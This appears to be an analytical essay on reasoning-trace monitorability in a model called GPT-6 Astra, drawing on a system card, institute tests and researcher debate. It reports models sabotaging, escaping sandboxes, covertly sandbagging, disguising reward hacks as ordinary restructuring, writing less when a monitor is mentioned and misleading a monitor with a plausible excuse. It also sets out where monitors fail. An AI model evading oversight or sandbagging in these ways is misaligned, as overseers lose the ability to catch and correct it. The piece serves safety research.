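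The scores soon rose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of its models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, keeping the lengths similar because shorter traces are easier to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Astra's score rose on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In the UK AI Security Institute's own test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%, though Astra's control also weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

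Two of OpenAI's examples show different kinds of control. In one, Astra had to answer a history question while thinking about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. It could probably recall the answer without any reasoning, so it didn't need the trace. In the other, Astra had to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. It did so throughout a trace that contained the actual calculation, so it could control the form of the reasoning it was using to solve the problem.

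### What ordinary traces reveal

Controllability measures what a model can do on request. OpenAI used its monitorability score to measure how much Astra's traces reveal when nobody asks it to hide anything. It used three monitors, each of which saw different parts of an episode.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
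| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Trace, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Astra's higher score for actions and outputs is less encouraging than it looks. On SHADE-Arena, Astra and Sol stole the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. On two other tests, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. Only two tests showed a clear improvement. In those, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged that something added to the prompt had influenced them.

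Astra's traces are less monitorable than Sol's mostly because they are shorter, and more of them are empty or nearly so. This lowers the score even if traces of any given length are as informative as before. To use invented numbers, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour in long traces and 50% in short ones. If Sol writes long traces 80% of the time and Astra 40%, the monitor catches 82% of Sol's misbehaviour and 66% of Astra's.

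A developer could reverse that kind of loss by having the model reason for longer, which is the monitorability tax in its second sense. When OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of its tests but not on two others, one about destructive actions and one about health questions in which a patient's opinion can sway the answer. On the health questions, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared unrelated to that opinion.

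On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Sol tended to describe a hack openly as a way round a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, but it makes a short trace harder to judge. The UK AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, though more compressed than Sol's and with more unclear phrases.

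Outsiders may see even less. During the institute's tests, OpenAI's public interface often failed to return a summary of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

### Tests with a reason to hide

OpenAI also gave Astra secret tasks or told it to underperform, then measured how often monitors noticed. The monitors did not see those instructions.

| Test | Monitor that reads the trace | Monitor that also reads actions |
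|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Astra evades it far more often than Sol | A monitor built for the test misses almost nothing |
| Escape from a restricted environment | Astra evades it mainly when it reasons little | Catches every escape |
| Attack on a planted target, with the trace monitor mentioned | Catches fewer than the 100% it catches otherwise | Catches every attack |
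| Underperformance on multiple-choice questions | Catches under 11% for Astra, nearly 100% for Sol | Catches almost none for either model |
| Underperformance on coding | Catches none for Astra | Catches 2.1% for Astra |

For the two underperformance tests, the trace monitor's figures and the 2.1% come from runs in which OpenAI explicitly told the model to avoid detection.

Monitors can learn from the model's actions most of what its traces no longer reveal about sabotage. An attack leaves commands that a monitor can recognise whatever the model writes about them. But OpenAI's production system has to decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the company's security team, and Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that threshold.

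Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is much harder to detect from actions, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or chose to fail. A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging could detect the intention in Sol's traces, but mostly couldn't in Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This weakens tests of dangerous capabilities, which rely on the model doing its best. Part of the problem predates Astra, since the first layer of the production monitor also caught almost none of Sol's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions.

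In the test with the planted target, OpenAI told Astra to carry out the attack, which it rarely did unprompted. When the prompt also mentioned that a monitor was reading the trace, but did not ask Astra to hide anything, Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no trace at all. Sol did not react this way. On the multiple-choice questions, mentioning the monitor made little difference to Astra's traces unless OpenAI also told it to evade the monitor.

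A trace can also mislead a monitor by giving a plausible explanation that makes a bad action look acceptable. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra started a model outside the monitored system. The monitor read the whole transcript but accepted Astra's explanation that the change was a permitted test. This was rare against a specialised monitor with full access.

OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra could not solve without written reasoning, each taking it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and asked it to solve one secretly while working on a software task. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with full access noticed every time. This is the most encouraging result, and OpenAI infers from it that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

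Mowshowitz disputes the inference. Even when a task requires a trace, a model can write down the innocent parts of its work and omit its purpose. The test favours the monitor, because a mathematics problem is conspicuous in a trace about software and the monitor was looking for one. Planning to sabotage software would look much more like the assigned work.

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it considers the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Mowshowitz objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of good alignment comes from reading traces, and Astra's traces reveal less. But if the two models misbehaved equally often in the simulation, the monitor would have to have caught Astra's misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous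 actions, given how well monitors with full access did in the other tests, but quite possible for subtler ones.

### How much Astra can do without a trace

OpenAI's limit on evasion depends on how much Astra can do without written reasoning. Researchers measure this no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

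*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider range of tests, including puzzles, programming and science questions. It estimated the horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

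The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths. In one common form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $a$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Astra was almost perfect on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so there were too few hard, long tasks to show where its ability ends. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the raw fit gave an implausible 2.5 hours. The researchers therefore added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which brought the horizon down to about 19 minutes.

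A commenter asked what justified that assumption, since it did not follow from the data. The researchers replied that Astra did badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long ones, and that adding only three such benchmarks would lower the estimate to an hour or less. This is reasonable, but it means the exact figure depends on the researchers' choice of assumption as well as on measurement. Among the 16 benchmarks that individually gave a usable horizon, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, although these exclude the benchmarks on which Astra did best.

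The raw scores, which do not depend on the curve, are much higher than GPT-5.5's, but the improvement is uneven. Without a reasoning trace, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku.

Astra's success rate also falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. With the fitted values of about 19 minutes for $h$ and 0.55 for $a$, Astra would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and on about 26% of tasks that take two hours. A developer therefore cannot assume that all reasoning for tasks below the horizon will be hidden, or that all reasoning for tasks above it will appear in the trace.

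The researchers also found that Astra scored about 12 percentage points higher on competition mathematics when the prompt ended with 500 tokens of counting. The counting contained no reasoning, but it apparently let the network do more computation. Text can therefore support some thinking without describing it. The gain was small or absent on most other tests, and the finding does not contradict OpenAI's result on much harder mathematics.

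Two commenters on the estimate disagreed about how serious this is, though the trend alarmed both. One thought that even a few minutes of planning was enough for a person to consider escaping and choose harmless-looking first steps, and that a model on a long task could do this repeatedly. The other replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided the companies are competent and the model was not underperforming in the tests.

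### The dispute over architecture

The public argument began around the time of Astra's release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Reports then claimed that OpenAI had deliberately accepted less visible reasoning to improve performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Pachocki and Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had both signed the 2025 position paper on protecting reasoning traces.

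The reports concerned recurrent depth, a technique that lets the network repeat some of its processing before it writes the next token, so that it does more steps outside the trace. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, this seems to make models more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent.

Greenblatt thought this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. But he accepted that Astra's recurrence appeared to be limited, so the model still needed written reasoning. He most feared that OpenAI would extend the technique until the model no longer needed it. Pachocki responded to the general alarm by saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that monitoring traces was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. The two disagreed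 more about how much recurrent depth had contributed to this trend than about the trend itself.

OpenAI's official account of the cause is narrower than some of the discussion suggests. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading pressure acted on the traces, and "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the change in controllability. It found that controllability correlated with no-CoT capability and rose during Astra's RL, whereas RL had reduced controllability in the earlier study.

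The two are plausibly linked, because a model that can answer without its trace can write whatever the prompt asks for there and still be right, as in the history example. But this does not explain cases like the physics problem, where Astra had to control a trace that it was also using. The correlation also covers only a few generations of models, and many other things changed between them. OpenAI could test the explanation by measuring controllability separately on problems that Astra can and cannot solve without a trace.

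In November OpenAI published a study of how training changed between GPT-5 and Astra. According to Inc. Russia, the study attributes the loss of transparency to architectural decisions, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as growing capability. That appears to contradict the September account.

The two can be partly reconciled, because OpenAI's denial in the system card covered only controllability. A deeper network may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, and so leave less in its trace, yet be no better at following instructions about the trace. But if no-CoT capability itself drives controllability, as the correlation suggests, an architectural change that raises one should also raise the other. OpenAI's denial would then hold only if the architecture contributed little, which Pachocki's figure makes believable but does not prove.

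In September, Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, had gone further than the system card. He attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both architecture and direct pressure. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the later study. Training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrent depth and one without, would show how much the architecture matters.

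Korbak had been looking for the cause of the rise in controllability, but OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that the three had been raising concerns about models' ability to conceal their thinking. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns. The three dispute its account. Outsiders still have to rely largely on OpenAI to explain what happened to Astra's traces.

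### Pressure that no grader applied directly

Mowshowitz accepts that capability gains explain much of the decline, but thinks the decline is too large for them to be the only cause. The earlier trend and Astra's general ability would have led him to expect a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. He suggests several other causes, including recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the traces, and training data that now contains many discussions of how companies monitor traces. He hopes OpenAI is wrong to blame capability, because a company can correct a training mistake but will not stop making models more capable.

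He also sees a pattern in the tests, with monitorability falling most where a model might have something to hide, such as destructive actions or sensitive health questions. The health results do not fit this pattern well. When a patient's opinion influenced Astra, its final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, which would be odd if Astra were trying to conceal it.

Pachocki's explanation includes something close to spillover. In an essay in September, he wrote that reasoning models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary between the trace and the output. He also pointed to models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning and to how much more capable they had become when not reasoning in writing.

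If blurred boundaries are an important cause of the loss, Astra's traces did come under pressure, even though no grader was supposed to read them. The remedy would then be a broader rule, or one of the ways of separating trace from output that researchers have tested against spillover. If the cause is mainly no-CoT capability, no rule about rewards would have prevented the loss. OpenAI has not published enough to tell which explanation is right. Its confidence that there was no significant direct pressure also depends on internal checks, which had missed such pressure in several of the GPT-5 models.

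### Whether a fading signal needs more protection

Some people at OpenAI concluded that developers should stop treating readable traces as something to preserve on principle. Joshua Achiam argued that the chain of thought was always too fragile to be a foundation for long-term safety, and that plans which depend on it will eventually fail. On this view, the rule against training on chains of thought matters less than its supporters think, because a company can follow it and still lose monitorability. Developers' effort would be better spent on methods that will work on future models.

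OpenAI has started to use some of these. Its expanded monitoring system begins with probes on a model's activations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript. The Astra tests give this approach some support, since monitors that could see actions caught nearly all the sabotage.

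Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that even if a tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the trace the best current tool for safety and interpretability. By their argument, the rule against training on chains of thought matters more as the traces reveal less. The reasoning that Astra still has to write down tends to come from its hardest tasks, which include the most elaborate plans, and direct pressure could remove evidence of those too. Monitoring actions and outputs might not make up for that loss, since it did not do so for sandbagging when the traces stopped revealing it.

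Astra's controllability is another reason for caution, because RL can only reinforce behavior that a model already produces sometimes. Suppose hiding a hack from a monitor were as easy for each model as following a CoT-Control instruction. If the model tried to hide a hack in each of 16 attempts at a task, GPT-5.5 Thinking would succeed at least once in 24% of such groups, Sol in 94%, and Astra in practically all of them. Under this assumption, a penalty on Astra's trace would have successful concealment to reinforce from the start of training.

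The comparison is rough because writing in lowercase is a different skill from concealing a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI therefore treats controllability as an indirect sign of risk. But the Astra results give no reason to think that penalising traces has become safer.

Achiam's argument gives developers much more reason to stop relying on the rule than to stop following it. Astra shows that keeping traces away from graders is not enough to keep the traces informative, but it does not show that letting graders read them would be harmless. A company can also invest in probes while still keeping traces out of its rewards. It is harder to decide whether to use training meant to make traces more informative. OpenAI is looking for ways to encourage monitorability without giving models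 an incentive to obfuscate, and some of these might reward the trace directly. If traces will become less informative anyway, a developer has less to lose by trying such methods, but it would need another measure to tell whether they had worked.

OpenAI has also said that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is. Mowshowitz wants the company to name it, so that competitors can commit to the same one. European regulators may see some of the evidence. TNW reports that OpenAI and the other companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the AI Office their evaluations of each model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

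A limit based on test scores would also have a weakness. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks, but asking it to be more monitorable didn't increase the number caught above the usual level. A model that could tell tests from real use might therefore earn an acceptable score with its ordinary traces, then write less informative ones after the tests.
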